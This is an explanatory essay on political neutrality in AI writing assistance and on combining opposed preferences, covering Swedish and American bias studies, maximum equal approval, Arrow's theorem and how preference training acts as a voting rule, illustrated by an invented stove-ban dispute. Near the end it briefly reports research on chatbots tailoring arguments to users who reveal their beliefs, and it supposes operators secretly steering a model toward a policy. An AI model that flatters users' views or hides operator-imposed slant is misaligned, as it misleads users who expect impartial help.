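*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) compares texts written by six models with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The researchers combined each of 107 policy proposals, such as introducing an aviation tax, with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a policy brief. Each combination had three versions, one asking for a text in favour, one asking for a text against, and one that the researchers call neutral. This made 24,717 prompts for each model and 148,302 responses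 in total. The researchers collected the texts in July and August 2026, shortly before Sweden's election.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each text on a five-step scale from entirely in favour (scored +2) to entirely against (scored −2). In the neutral version, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, but Grok did so on only nine. On 50 proposals, most of Grok's texts argued only in favour. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal.

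The prompts probably explain much of that last result. The paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A model that argues for the euro is doing what the user asked, so the result is weak evidence of the model's own leanings. Comparisons between models are more informative because all six had the same prompts. Grok scored +1.2 on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged about zero. It scored −0.5 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged +0.8.

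The centre-left Social Democrats were numerically the closest party to all six models, but none of the differences in distance between parties was statistically significant. Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents this as a position near the centre of Swedish politics.

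The distance measure makes that conclusion less certain. Parties could score −2, −1, +1 or +2 on a proposal, but never 0. A model that always wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0, which is one point away from a party that mildly agreed or disagreed with every proposal and two points away from a party that completely agreed or disagreed. The model would seem closest to whichever party expressed its positions most mildly, whatever those positions were. Human coders also had not yet finished checking the classifications.

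Even a reliable measure of the middle would depend on which parties a country has. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in an earlier American study with a similar method, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. In the invented city, the phase-out lies between the ban and no change, but the stove installers want it, so a system that always recommended it would be taking their side.

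### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes testing an AI system's neutrality on a controversial topic by asking people on each side whether its answer fairly includes their perspective. As many people as possible should approve of the answer, with the same percentage approving on each side. He calls this maximum equal approval and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

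Stray and colleagues formally define political neutrality as approval from opposing sides. They draw on work on mediation, where a neutral party is useful because both sides trust it. They would rather have opposing groups share a source of information they both trust than each rely on one the other distrusts. They think some widely used AI systems should be neutral, but not that all of them must be.

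Suppose a system drafts three answers about the invented stove ban, and supporters and opponents of the ban rate each one from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval). The table shows each side's average rating for each answer.

| Answer | Supporters of the ban | Opponents of the ban | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The first step is to remove any answer if one side prefers another answer and the other side likes that alternative at least as much. This removes answer C, because both sides prefer B. Answers A and B remain, because supporters prefer A and opponents prefer B. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier. The second step is to choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval between the sides, which is B. Answer C has no gap, but choosing it would leave both sides less satisfied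 than B would.

If s₁(y) and s₂(y) are the two sides' approval of answer y, the neutral answer is the one on the frontier that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|. If small changes in wording could change approval by any small amount, the frontier would be a continuous line. Along it, one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls, so the two could be equal at no more than one point.

When there are only a few answers to choose from, choosing the one with the smallest gap can work badly. Suppose one answer is rated 0.90 by one side and 0.60 by the other, and a second is rated 0.59 and 0.61. Both are on the frontier, and the second has the smaller gap, but choosing it over the first lowers one side's rating by 0.31 and raises the other's by only 0.01. Another rule is to choose the answer whose lower rating is highest, which here is the first. Dong and colleagues' bridging score for proposals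 works this way. Stray and colleagues tried both rules and a third based on ratios, and found that the choice of rule made little difference in their data.

### What the PARETO study found

Stray and colleagues recruited 7,434 Americans to find out whether people who disagree can approve of the same answer. The researchers chose 20 issues that divide the country over values, including abortion, gun control and immigration, and adapted ten prompts for each issue from Reddit posts. The prompts ranged from neutral questions to strongly worded ones on either side.

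Each of the 200 prompts received eight answers, 1,600 in all. For each prompt, five were default answers from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer from each side's perspective and one balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a final sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

Each participant stated a position on four issues, then rated one answer per issue without knowing which model had written it. They said how far they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings. The table gives average approval on the same scale from 0 to 1. Its last column shows how often each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval for an issue.

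| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% of issues |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

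The balanced answers did best, with an average difference between the sides of less than 5 per cent. Grok's default answers had an equally small average gap but pleased both sides less, much like answer C in the stove example. Every other model's default answers leaned liberal on average, GPT's most of all. But on school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, most of the defaults did better with conservatives. Grok's lean changed direction between issues.

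Conservatives and liberals each rated the balanced answers 0.06 lower than answers written from their own perspective, a surprisingly small drop of about 8 per cent. The drop was much larger on some issues, at 26 per cent for conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent for liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these lower ratings to people disapproving of any answer that includes the other side. One participant complained that school vouchers did not have two sides because their supporters were simply wrong.

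Answers to charged prompts received significantly lower approval than answers to neutral ones, especially the models' default answers. A test that uses only carefully worded survey questions would therefore make models look better than they are. Even PARETO may overestimate approval, because participants rated answers to other people's questions. Someone who has just typed an angry post about stoves might be less tolerant of a paragraph defending stoves.

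The approval was also moderate. The score of 0.68 is slightly below 0.75, which means agreeing with "I approve", on a scale where 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing. Each answer had only about 19 raters on average, so the study is much better suited to comparing kinds of answer across an issue than to finding the best answer to a particular prompt. GPT 5.4 wrote all the balanced answers, so the results don't show how well other models would do with the same instructions.

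Another finding was that people's positions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether they were generally liberal or conservative. This counts against tests that sort everything into left and right. The invented stove dispute could easily be similar, with Republicans and Democrats on both sides. If so, a system could pass every test of partisan balance and still consistently favour the clean-air group.

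### Rules that developers and governments set

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) is its published set of rules for model behaviour. Each rule has a level of authority that determines who can change it. Nobody outside the company can override the highest rules, but users, and developers who build products on OpenAI's models, can change many of the defaults. OpenAI also says in the document that it won't allow its models to be used for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes".

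Objectivity is one of the defaults. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override it, and that a model shouldn't drift from it because of hints about what the user wants to hear. A member of the clean-air group could tell ChatGPT to argue for the ban, but just mentioning her membership shouldn't change its answer. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists two related rules from an early 2025 version. The model should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and no topic is off limits unless a stricter rule excludes it.

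OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT and its other products. The promise doesn't cover other companies or public bodies that build on its models. If the invented council set up a stove assistant, the council could explicitly override the objectivity default, as long as it followed OpenAI's stricter rules, and residents might never see the instruction. Anyone using such an assistant should be able to find out whether its operator has told it to favour a policy.

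Anthropic says it wants Claude to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, the company also wants Claude to avoid making political claims without proof and to avoid being seen as either conservative or liberal. These aims combine two meanings of neutrality, treating mirrored requests alike and hiding an opinion. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes the company admitting that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

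In July 2025 the White House issued an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that required "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors, according to Stray and colleagues. They say companies have since tuned their models against various tests of neutrality. The Decoder argues that Anthropic's approach brings Claude into line with current political demands in the United States.

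Companies have good reasons to want neutral models whatever the government demands, since their customers disagree about politics. But a government is a party to many political disputes, so an official who can decide that a contractor's model is biased can reward models that agree with the government. A test based on approval from people on both sides would reduce this risk if someone other than the government chose the issues, sides and raters.

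### Whether neutrality is possible

In 2025 Fisher and colleagues argued that political neutrality in AI is impossible, and proposed ways to approximate it. Bruinsma and colleagues write that neutrality has competing and sometimes incompatible meanings, and that removing all political judgement is neither feasible nor necessarily desirable. The stove example supports their view, because even to give a balanced answer, an AI system has to start with one side, call the smoke either "pollution" or "wood smoke", and decide that a ban on stoves is worth debating but a ban on barbecues isn't.

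Stray and colleagues agree that a system can't discuss a controversial question without taking some view of it. They use a less demanding definition of neutrality, in which opposing sides approve of the answer about equally and as highly as possible. Under this definition, neutrality is a matter of degree. GPT's default answers had an approval gap of 0.12 between the sides and its balanced answers had a gap of 0.01, so the balanced answers were much closer to perfect neutrality, though neither set reached it.

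Some gaps in approval may be due more to the raters than to the answer. Researchers have repeatedly found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. If one side has this reaction more strongly, or distrusts AI more, an answer would have to favour that side to get equal approval. The nearly equal ratings for PARETO's balanced answers suggest that this isn't a large problem for the American issues tested, at least on average.

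### Approval and accuracy

People can approve of an answer because of what it leaves out. Stray and colleagues expect each side to object to weak arguments for its own view and misleading ones for the other. They cite research in which partisan motives helped people check facts, but they haven't tested whether maximum equal approval makes answers more accurate.

Opposing sides have a reason to object to an omission only when it hurts one of them. Suppose every option for the invented city, including no change, would require higher taxes. Supporters and opponents of the ban might both prefer an answer that doesn't mention this, so neither would have a reason to complain. Or suppose an answer correctly tells the 25 residents who think wood smoke is harmless that they are wrong. Their ratings would probably fall, and a system trained to maximise approval would learn to be vaguer about smoke.

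Asking people whether an answer is fair, rather than whether they approve of it, may help a little. In PARETO, agreement that an answer was fair was no more than 2 per cent lower on average for balanced answers than for one-sided ones, while approval was about 8 per cent lower. But ratings on all the statements were strongly correlated, so people who liked an answer tended to call it fair too.

A better safeguard is to check accuracy before approval. The system would discard answers that contain false claims or omit facts that matter to the decision, then choose among the rest by approval. Deciding which facts matter is partly a value judgement, so this doesn't remove every dispute, but it keeps popular errors out of the answer.

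### More than two sides

The stove example divided the city into supporters and opponents of the ban, but the opponents include two groups. Answer B's 0.66 among the 64 opponents could be an average of 0.90 from the 33 residents who want the phase-out and 0.40 from the 31 who want no change. The wood-heating households would then dislike the answer that counts as neutral under the two-sided test. If answer C scores 0.60 with all three groups, it wins instead of B when each answer is judged by its least satisfied group.

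Stray and colleagues recognise that a question may have more than two sides and suggest a method for finding them. When it picks k sides in a population of n people, the method guarantees representation to any group that is cohesive enough and has at least n/k members. In the invented city, picking three sides sets the threshold at 33.3 people, so only the clean-air group, with 36 members, is guaranteed representation. Picking four lowers the threshold to 25, and all three groups qualify. The choice of k therefore decides whether the city's wood-heating households are guaranteed a place. The four residents who want the city to buy heaters before any ban would be guaranteed one only if the method picked at least 25 sides.

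Giving each side equal weight, whatever its size, protects minorities. Stray and colleagues make this point in reply to critics who say that formal equality preserves existing inequalities. But equal weight also protects powerful minorities. In a dispute between a few stove manufacturers and thousands of people with lung disease, the manufacturers' approval would count as much as the patients'. Stray and colleagues reply that people often disagree about which side has more power, so equality is a reasonable starting point, though they accept that it may sometimes be the wrong one.

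### Whether a system should give its own verdict

A balanced answer can frustrate someone who wants a recommendation. One PARETO participant liked Grok's answer on gun control because it stated its conclusion immediately. Other participants complained that balanced answers gave equal respect to a bad position. A system that reasons well might also notice something both sides have missed, and withholding its conclusion could deprive people of useful advice.

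In general, few people ask AI systems for political verdicts. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only about 0.01 per cent of them asked whom or what to vote for. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to want help deciding in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A referendum on wood stoves would be one of these contests. Voters would have few other sources to compare with the system's answer, so a small lean could matter more than in a presidential election.

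The best reason for a widely used assistant not to volunteer a verdict on a question like the stove ban is that it may privately advise people on every side and give thousands of them the same recommendation. A newspaper that endorses the ban is one voice among several, and its readers know it has opinions. OpenAI also acknowledges that intelligence alone doesn't tell a model which trade-offs between values to make.

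The case for neutrality is weaker on questions that don't depend on values that people weigh differently, such as whether wood smoke is harmless. Declining to say that it is harmful would make a system less useful without making it fairer.

For the remaining questions, a system can give verdicts that depend on the user's priorities. It might tell a resident that the ban is better if she cares most about reducing smoke quickly, and the phase-out is better if she cares most about sparing poor households the cost of a new heater, provided that the forecasts support both claims. It can ask which matters more to her and then help her apply her answer. If she still wants to know what the system would choose, it could decline and explain why, or choose and explain how it weighed the considerations. Either is more honest than a recommendation disguised as a summary. Choosing becomes risky if the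 system changes its choice to suit each user, because both sides would then believe that an impartial adviser agreed with them.

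## Combining opposed judgements into one verdict

A chatbot can give each resident of the invented city advice that fits her own priorities, but the council can adopt only one rule on stoves. Suppose the council asks an AI system which option the residents want overall. The ban has the most first choices. Unlike full rankings, though, first choices don't show what the other 64 residents would settle for.

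| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-air group (36) | Ban | Phase-out | No change |
| Installers and owners of modern stoves (33) | Phase-out | No change | Ban |
| Wood-heating households (31) | No change | Ban | Phase-out |

The households rank the ban second because it would bring them compensation on a fixed date, which the phase-out would not.

### A majority against every option

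With these rankings, the ban beats the phase-out by 67 to 33, because the households side with the clean-air group. The phase-out beats making no change by 69 to 31, but making no change beats the ban by 64 to 36. Whichever option the council adopts, at least 64 residents would prefer the same alternative.

The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). Each resident's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when someone combines the rankings.

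In a cycle, the answer depends on which options the question compares. If an official asks whether residents prefer a ban on stoves to a phase-out, the correct answer is yes, by two to one. If she asks whether they prefer the present rules to a ban, the answer is also yes, by almost as large a margin. A council that votes on two options at a time has the same problem, because the option left out of the first vote wins the second. For example, if the council first votes between the ban and the phase-out, the ban wins and then loses to no change.

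The example is designed to produce a cycle, and a small change would remove it. If the households ranked the phase-out above the ban, the phase-out would beat both rivals. The three options would then lie on a line from strict to lenient, and no group would rank the middle one last. Many real disputes probably have this structure. But a system can't rule out a cycle without people's full rankings, which letters to a council seldom contain.

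### Different rules, different winners

One way to resolve a cycle is the Borda count, which gives an option two points from each resident who ranks it first, one from each who ranks it second and none from the rest. The ban gets 103 points, the phase-out 102 and no change 95, so the ban wins.

Now suppose the council adds a slower phase-out, and every resident ranks it just below the original. With four options, a first-place ranking is worth three points.

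| Option | Points with three options | Points with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 103 | 170 |
| Phase-out | 102 | 202 |
| Slower phase-out | – | 102 |
| No change | 95 | 126 |

The original phase-out now wins easily, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three options. Each of those options gains a point from every resident who prefers it to the new phase-out. The original phase-out gains 100 points because all 100 residents prefer it to the new one, while the ban gains 67 and no change gains 31. An official who wanted the original phase-out could therefore help it to win by proposing a worse version of it.

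Some other rules resist this trick. Instant runoff and ranked pairs both choose the ban with or without the slower phase-out. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. Here it removes the slower phase-out and then no change, and the ban wins with the households' votes. Ranked pairs resolves a cycle like this one by ignoring its narrowest majority, which here is the 64 to 36 majority for no change over the ban, so the ban wins again.

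Sensible rules for combining judgements don't always agree. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options. Four rank them A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A. The Borda count elects C, instant runoff elects A, and ranked pairs elects B.

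### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid such trouble. He listed conditions that a good rule for combining rankings might have to meet, instead of testing rules one at a time. The modern version of his list has five conditions.

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for any combination of rankings that people might have.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
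- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The combined order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single person whose preferences the combined ranking always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and more than one person. Majority votes on pairs of options fail the second condition, as the stove cycle shows. The Borda count fails the fourth. If nine of the 33 installers and owners moved no change above the phase-out, no change would rise to 104 points and overtake the ban, which would stay at 103. Yet no resident would have changed how they rank the ban against no change.

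The theorem doesn't establish that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, because its independence condition is open to doubt. The encyclopedia reports that some people, following the political scientist William Riker, do draw that conclusion. But a resident who ranks two other options between the ban and no change may well care more about the difference between the ban and no change than a resident who ranks them side by side. It isn't obviously a mistake for a rule to use this information, as the Borda count does. Conitzer and colleagues similarly conclude from later research that a rule must relax the independence condition to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes.

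Many usable rules remain, and a council that picks one before it knows the rankings has a fair procedure. The theorem is a bigger problem for an AI system asked what residents want "overall", because the system has to use some rule to answer, and the person asking usually can't tell which.

### Agreeing with the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

Rankings leave out people's reasons, but combining reasons raises a separate problem. Suppose all the residents agree that a ban is right if and only if both wood smoke does serious harm and households can afford replacement heaters.

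| Group | Serious harm? | Affordable? | Is a ban right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-air group (36) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Installers and owners (33) | No | Yes | No |
| Wood-heating households (31) | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (67) | Yes (69) | No (64) |

A majority accepts each premise, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The words "if and only if" are essential. If residents thought only that a ban would be wrong unless both premises were true, they could consistently accept both premises and reject the ban for some other reason.

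This is the discursive dilemma, and it extends beyond majority voting. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent collective judgements if it accepts any consistent set of individual judgements, counts everyone equally and applies the same rule to every proposition. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) showed that the problem disappears if people can be arranged in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. The three stove groups can't be arranged this way, but they could be if the households rejected both premises, and the majority's judgements would then be consistent.

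An AI system could easily run into this dilemma. The software behind DOCKET splits public comments into single claims, and a city could do the same and count support for each claim. The city would then report that most residents believe smoke is seriously harmful and that most believe new heaters are affordable. A reader, or another AI system, would naturally infer that most residents support a ban.

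The council could vote on the premises and accept the conclusion that follows, which would give it a ban and majority-backed reasons for it. It could also vote only on the conclusion, which would respect what most residents want but leave the council without an explanation that a majority supports. However, evidence is a better way than voting to settle factual premises, such as whether the smoke is harmful. Affordability is partly a question of value, because people may disagree about whether a family that must give up its holiday can "afford" a heater. For the value question, the system should report how many residents hold each combination of judgements, for example that 31 accept that the smoke is harmful but not that a heater is affordable.

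### Strength of feeling

The analysis so far treats mild and strong preferences alike. Suppose instead that each resident rates her first choice 1, her last choice 0 and her second choice somewhere in between. The table shows each option's average rating when one group likes its second choice almost as much as its first (0.9) and the other two groups hardly like their second choices (0.1).

| Group that likes its second choice | Ban | Phase-out | No change |
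|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-air group | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Installers and owners | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Wood-heating households | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The rankings are the same in all three rows, but each row has a different winner by a wide margin. A system given only the rankings can't determine which row describes the city.

Using ratings requires comparing how much different people gain or lose. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Even giving everybody the same scale from 0 to 1 assumes that a family left with a cold house loses exactly as much as a shopkeeper left with unsold stoves. If the households' ratings counted three times as much, "no change" would win in the first row instead of the phase-out.

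Arrow's scepticism about comparing harms between people is hard to accept in extreme cases. Hardly anyone doubts that a child's asthma attack is worse than a neighbour's mild annoyance at losing a cosy fire. His scepticism is much more reasonable when the harms are closer in size, and in those cases the comparison would often decide the result. Protecting whoever does worst also requires comparing harms. Each of the three options is some group's last choice, so the council would still have to judge which group would be harmed most by getting its last choice.

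### Weights, tactics and permanent losers

Counting every resident once is a choice of weights. If each group had one vote regardless of its size, the Borda count would be a three-way tie. If the households had extra votes because they have more at stake, as Angell and Huseby's argument might suggest, the result would depend on how many. With 1.2 votes each, the ban still wins on Borda points, but with 1.3 votes each, the winner is "no change". Nobody could measure stakes that precisely, so when a result is this close, the system should report that reasonable weights give different winners.

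People may also misreport their views. Under the Borda count, the nine installers and owners who moved the no-change option to the top of their rankings might only be pretending to like it best, so that it wins instead of the ban, which they like less. But if 12 members of the clean-air group expected this, they could pretend to prefer the phase-out to the ban, and the phase-out would win. The outcome would then depend on how well each group had guessed the other's tactics.

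Ratings are even easier to manipulate. In the first row of the table, the clean-air group honestly rates the phase-out 0.9, and the phase-out wins. If its members all rated it 0 instead, they would get the ban. A vote on premises also encourages dishonesty, because an installer who opposes the ban has a reason to deny that heaters are affordable. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who rate a chatbot's answers can have the same incentive to misreport. One rater among thousands has little influence, so the danger comes mainly from organised campaigns.

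A rule that seems fair for one decision can be unfair over many. Suppose the council makes ten decisions about heating, and the 31 households disagree with the other 69 residents each time. Under majority rule, the households lose all ten. If the council drew lots weighted by group size, the households would win about three. Few people would want to choose laws by lot, but a council can notice that the same group keeps losing and give its objections more attention. A language model gives millions of answers, so a minority whose view is outvoted in training may lose in nearly all of them.

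### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference training ranks answers by their Borda count, so all of this applies to AI development. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results and gives a short version of the proof. Training adjusts each answer's reward until its predicted chance of winning, averaged over the answers it might face, equals its actual average among raters, which is its Borda score. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. The proof assumes unlimited data and that each answer's reward can be set independently.

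If the three stove options were answers that all 100 residents had compared in pairs, the ban would win 51.5 per cent of its comparisons, the phase-out 51 per cent and no change 47.5 per cent. The reward model would therefore narrowly rank the ban first. Before training, many developers replace raters' individual choices with the majority's choice, a step they may see as tidying the data. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an option beats. Each stove option beats one, so the three would tie.

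A language model asked for several candidate answers often writes near-copies of the same one, similar to the slower phase-out. The number of copies depends largely on chance, but it can change which answer gets the highest reward. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. This helps, but somebody must still decide what counts as a close resemblance. A phase-out over five years and one over 20 use nearly the same words, but a family that has to buy a heater may see them as completely different policies.

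If every rater prefers one answer to another, the Borda count always ranks it higher, but a real reward model might not. A reward model calculates all its scores from the same parameters, so improving its fit on common comparisons can worsen its fit on rare ones. Ge and colleagues proved that a simple kind of reward model can rank the unanimously preferred answer lower, but they did not show that this happens often.

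The last stage of training can turn a narrow majority among raters into near-uniform answers from the model. In the standard formula, this stage multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by e^(βg), where g is the gap between their rewards and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose two answers were equally likely before training and raters prefer one by 60 to 40, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. If β is 1, the model gives the more popular answer 60 per cent of the time. If β is 5, it does so 88 per cent of the time, and if β is 10, 98 per cent, so the 40 per cent of raters who prefer the other answer would see it about one time in fifty.

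Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose their rule for combining judgements deliberately, using results from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. They want developers to justify whom they ask, what kind of feedback they collect and how they combine it. They expect this to make systems fairer, more widely accepted and more accurate on factual questions, the last because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. Choosing the rule openly doesn't avoid the limits set by Arrow's theorem, and people who dislike the result may attack the rule, but openness allows people to criticise or defend a rule that would otherwise be hidden.

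### How far training can fall short

Even if the aim is only to satisfy users on average, comparisons don't contain enough information to guarantee it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the shortfall by "distortion", the worst-case ratio between the highest average satisfaction a model could have achieved and what it did achieve. A distortion of 2 means that users could be getting half the satisfaction they might have had.

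They assume that each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, where β measures how reliably choices follow values. (This β is unrelated to the one for training pressure.) Their lower bound comes from a case in which a small minority cares a great deal. Suppose β is 5. About 20 of 100 people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, and the remaining 80 value that answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. The 20 almost always choose their answer, while the 80 have such a weak preference that they choose against it only 62 per cent of the time. The answer therefore wins about half of its comparisons and looks no better than the others, although its average value is about two and a half times theirs.

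When each person makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Standard training does worse. When nothing limits how far it can change the model, its distortion is greater than this bound and at most the bound's square, about 6.4 in this case. When training must keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, as developers usually require, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. That can happen if raters mostly compared answers with one that the model hardly ever gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons well and may misjudge the answers the model does give.

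A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It drops the single score and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. With no limit on change, the mixture for the stove options is 38 per cent ban, 28 per cent phase-out and 34 per cent no change. Against the ban, the 28 per cent of draws that pick the phase-out lose by 34 points, which exactly offsets the 34 per cent that pick no change and win by 28. Adding the slower phase-out leaves this mixture unchanged, though Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that near-copies can sometimes alter such mixtures.

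These are worst cases over every imaginable population, so they don't show that real chatbots fail to provide most of the satisfaction they could. Average satisfaction is also not obviously the correct goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving more weight to extreme preferences would help the low-income students in their grant example, but could be dangerous if the people with the strongest preferences were extremists.

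One way to do better is to give different users different answers. If half of a chatbot's users want one answer and half want another, any single answer satisfies only half of them, but a system that knows who wants which can satisfy everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that extends the Nash guarantee to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For the group it served worst, the best fixed mixture of coffees would have been 8 per cent better than what the method provided, compared with 28 per cent for ordinary Nash learning.

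Coffee is an easy case because one person's cup doesn't affect another's. A stove ban is harder, because if a city exempts some households, their neighbours still breathe the smoke. If a chatbot gave the clean-air group only arguments for the ban because members rated those highly, it would be showing the behaviour that Mundada and colleagues found when users revealed their beliefs.

### Keeping the disagreement in the data

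Developers can also preserve disagreement during training. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling conflicting ratings of answers to prompts about gender. At least two people had rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they disagreed on about 85 per cent of them. The table shows how much each method changed the toxicity of the trained models' answers, averaged over seven models.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
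|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information and that consensus methods suppress minority perspectives. Their comparison with full agreement is weak evidence for this, because requiring full agreement discarded most of the data. Using every rating also gave the models about three times as many ratings as using one per answer. Averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per answer, so comparing them is more telling. Averaging did much better than majority voting and almost as well as using every rating. An average still reflects a minority's strong objection, which a majority vote discards. The experiment therefore supports using all the ratings, but it doesn't show that training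 must keep them separate.

How the ratings were combined also mattered more than the sex of the raters. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035, while using every rating instead of the majority's lowered it by 0.084. The models were small, and their toxicity was scored by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time. Most people want lower toxicity, so the experiment provides little evidence about disputes where improving the result for one group makes it worse for another.

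For such disputes, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several weighted reward models instead of one. The weights are meant to make the models "pairwise calibrated": for any two answers, the weighted share of models that rank the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. Three reward models with the rankings of the three stove groups, weighted 36, 33 and 31 per cent, would reproduce all three majorities exactly. A single reward model ranks the options in one order, so it must contradict at least one majority.

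Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, but an approximately calibrated set can be small. To keep the average squared error within ε, a number of models proportional to 1/ε is enough. Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time, training each new model on the existing set's remaining errors and then readjusting all the weights. They tested this on four datasets with versions of Llama 3 8B, an old and small model. Sets of two to four reward models matched the raters' divisions better than any single model with a fixed order could, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

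The method doesn't require anyone to sort raters into groups. This avoids stereotypes, but a calibrated set could represent groups that don't exist, because different groups can produce identical comparisons. Suppose a city's residents split evenly on every pair of stove options. Half might rank them ban, phase-out, no change, and the other half the reverse, so that the phase-out is nobody's first choice. Or half might rank them phase-out, ban, no change, and the other half the reverse, so that the phase-out is the first choice of half the city. A city that wants to know what its wood-heating households think therefore still has to ask them.

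A developer can use such a set for Overton or steerable pluralism, or for distributional pluralism by picking answers at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested issues, a neutral answer may be safer than one that mirrors the population.

### Which tasks need a single verdict

These difficulties arise only when somebody insists on one answer, which many tasks, such as summarising the residents' positions or writing a campaigner's speech, don't require. Even someone who has to choose may be better off with a short list. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe a method that produces a small set of differently trained models, so that for each of many ways of weighing people's interests, at least one model is nearly the best available. Decision-makers can then compare the models without first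 committing to a single definition of the public good.

This reply is right about most of the requests in the stove example, but a summary can contain a verdict nobody asked for. "Most residents oppose the ban" is true in the invented city, but so are the same statements about the phase-out and about no change, if "oppose" means preferring some other option. A system that reported only the first statement would make the ban look uniquely unpopular. It should give all three pairwise results, which takes one sentence.

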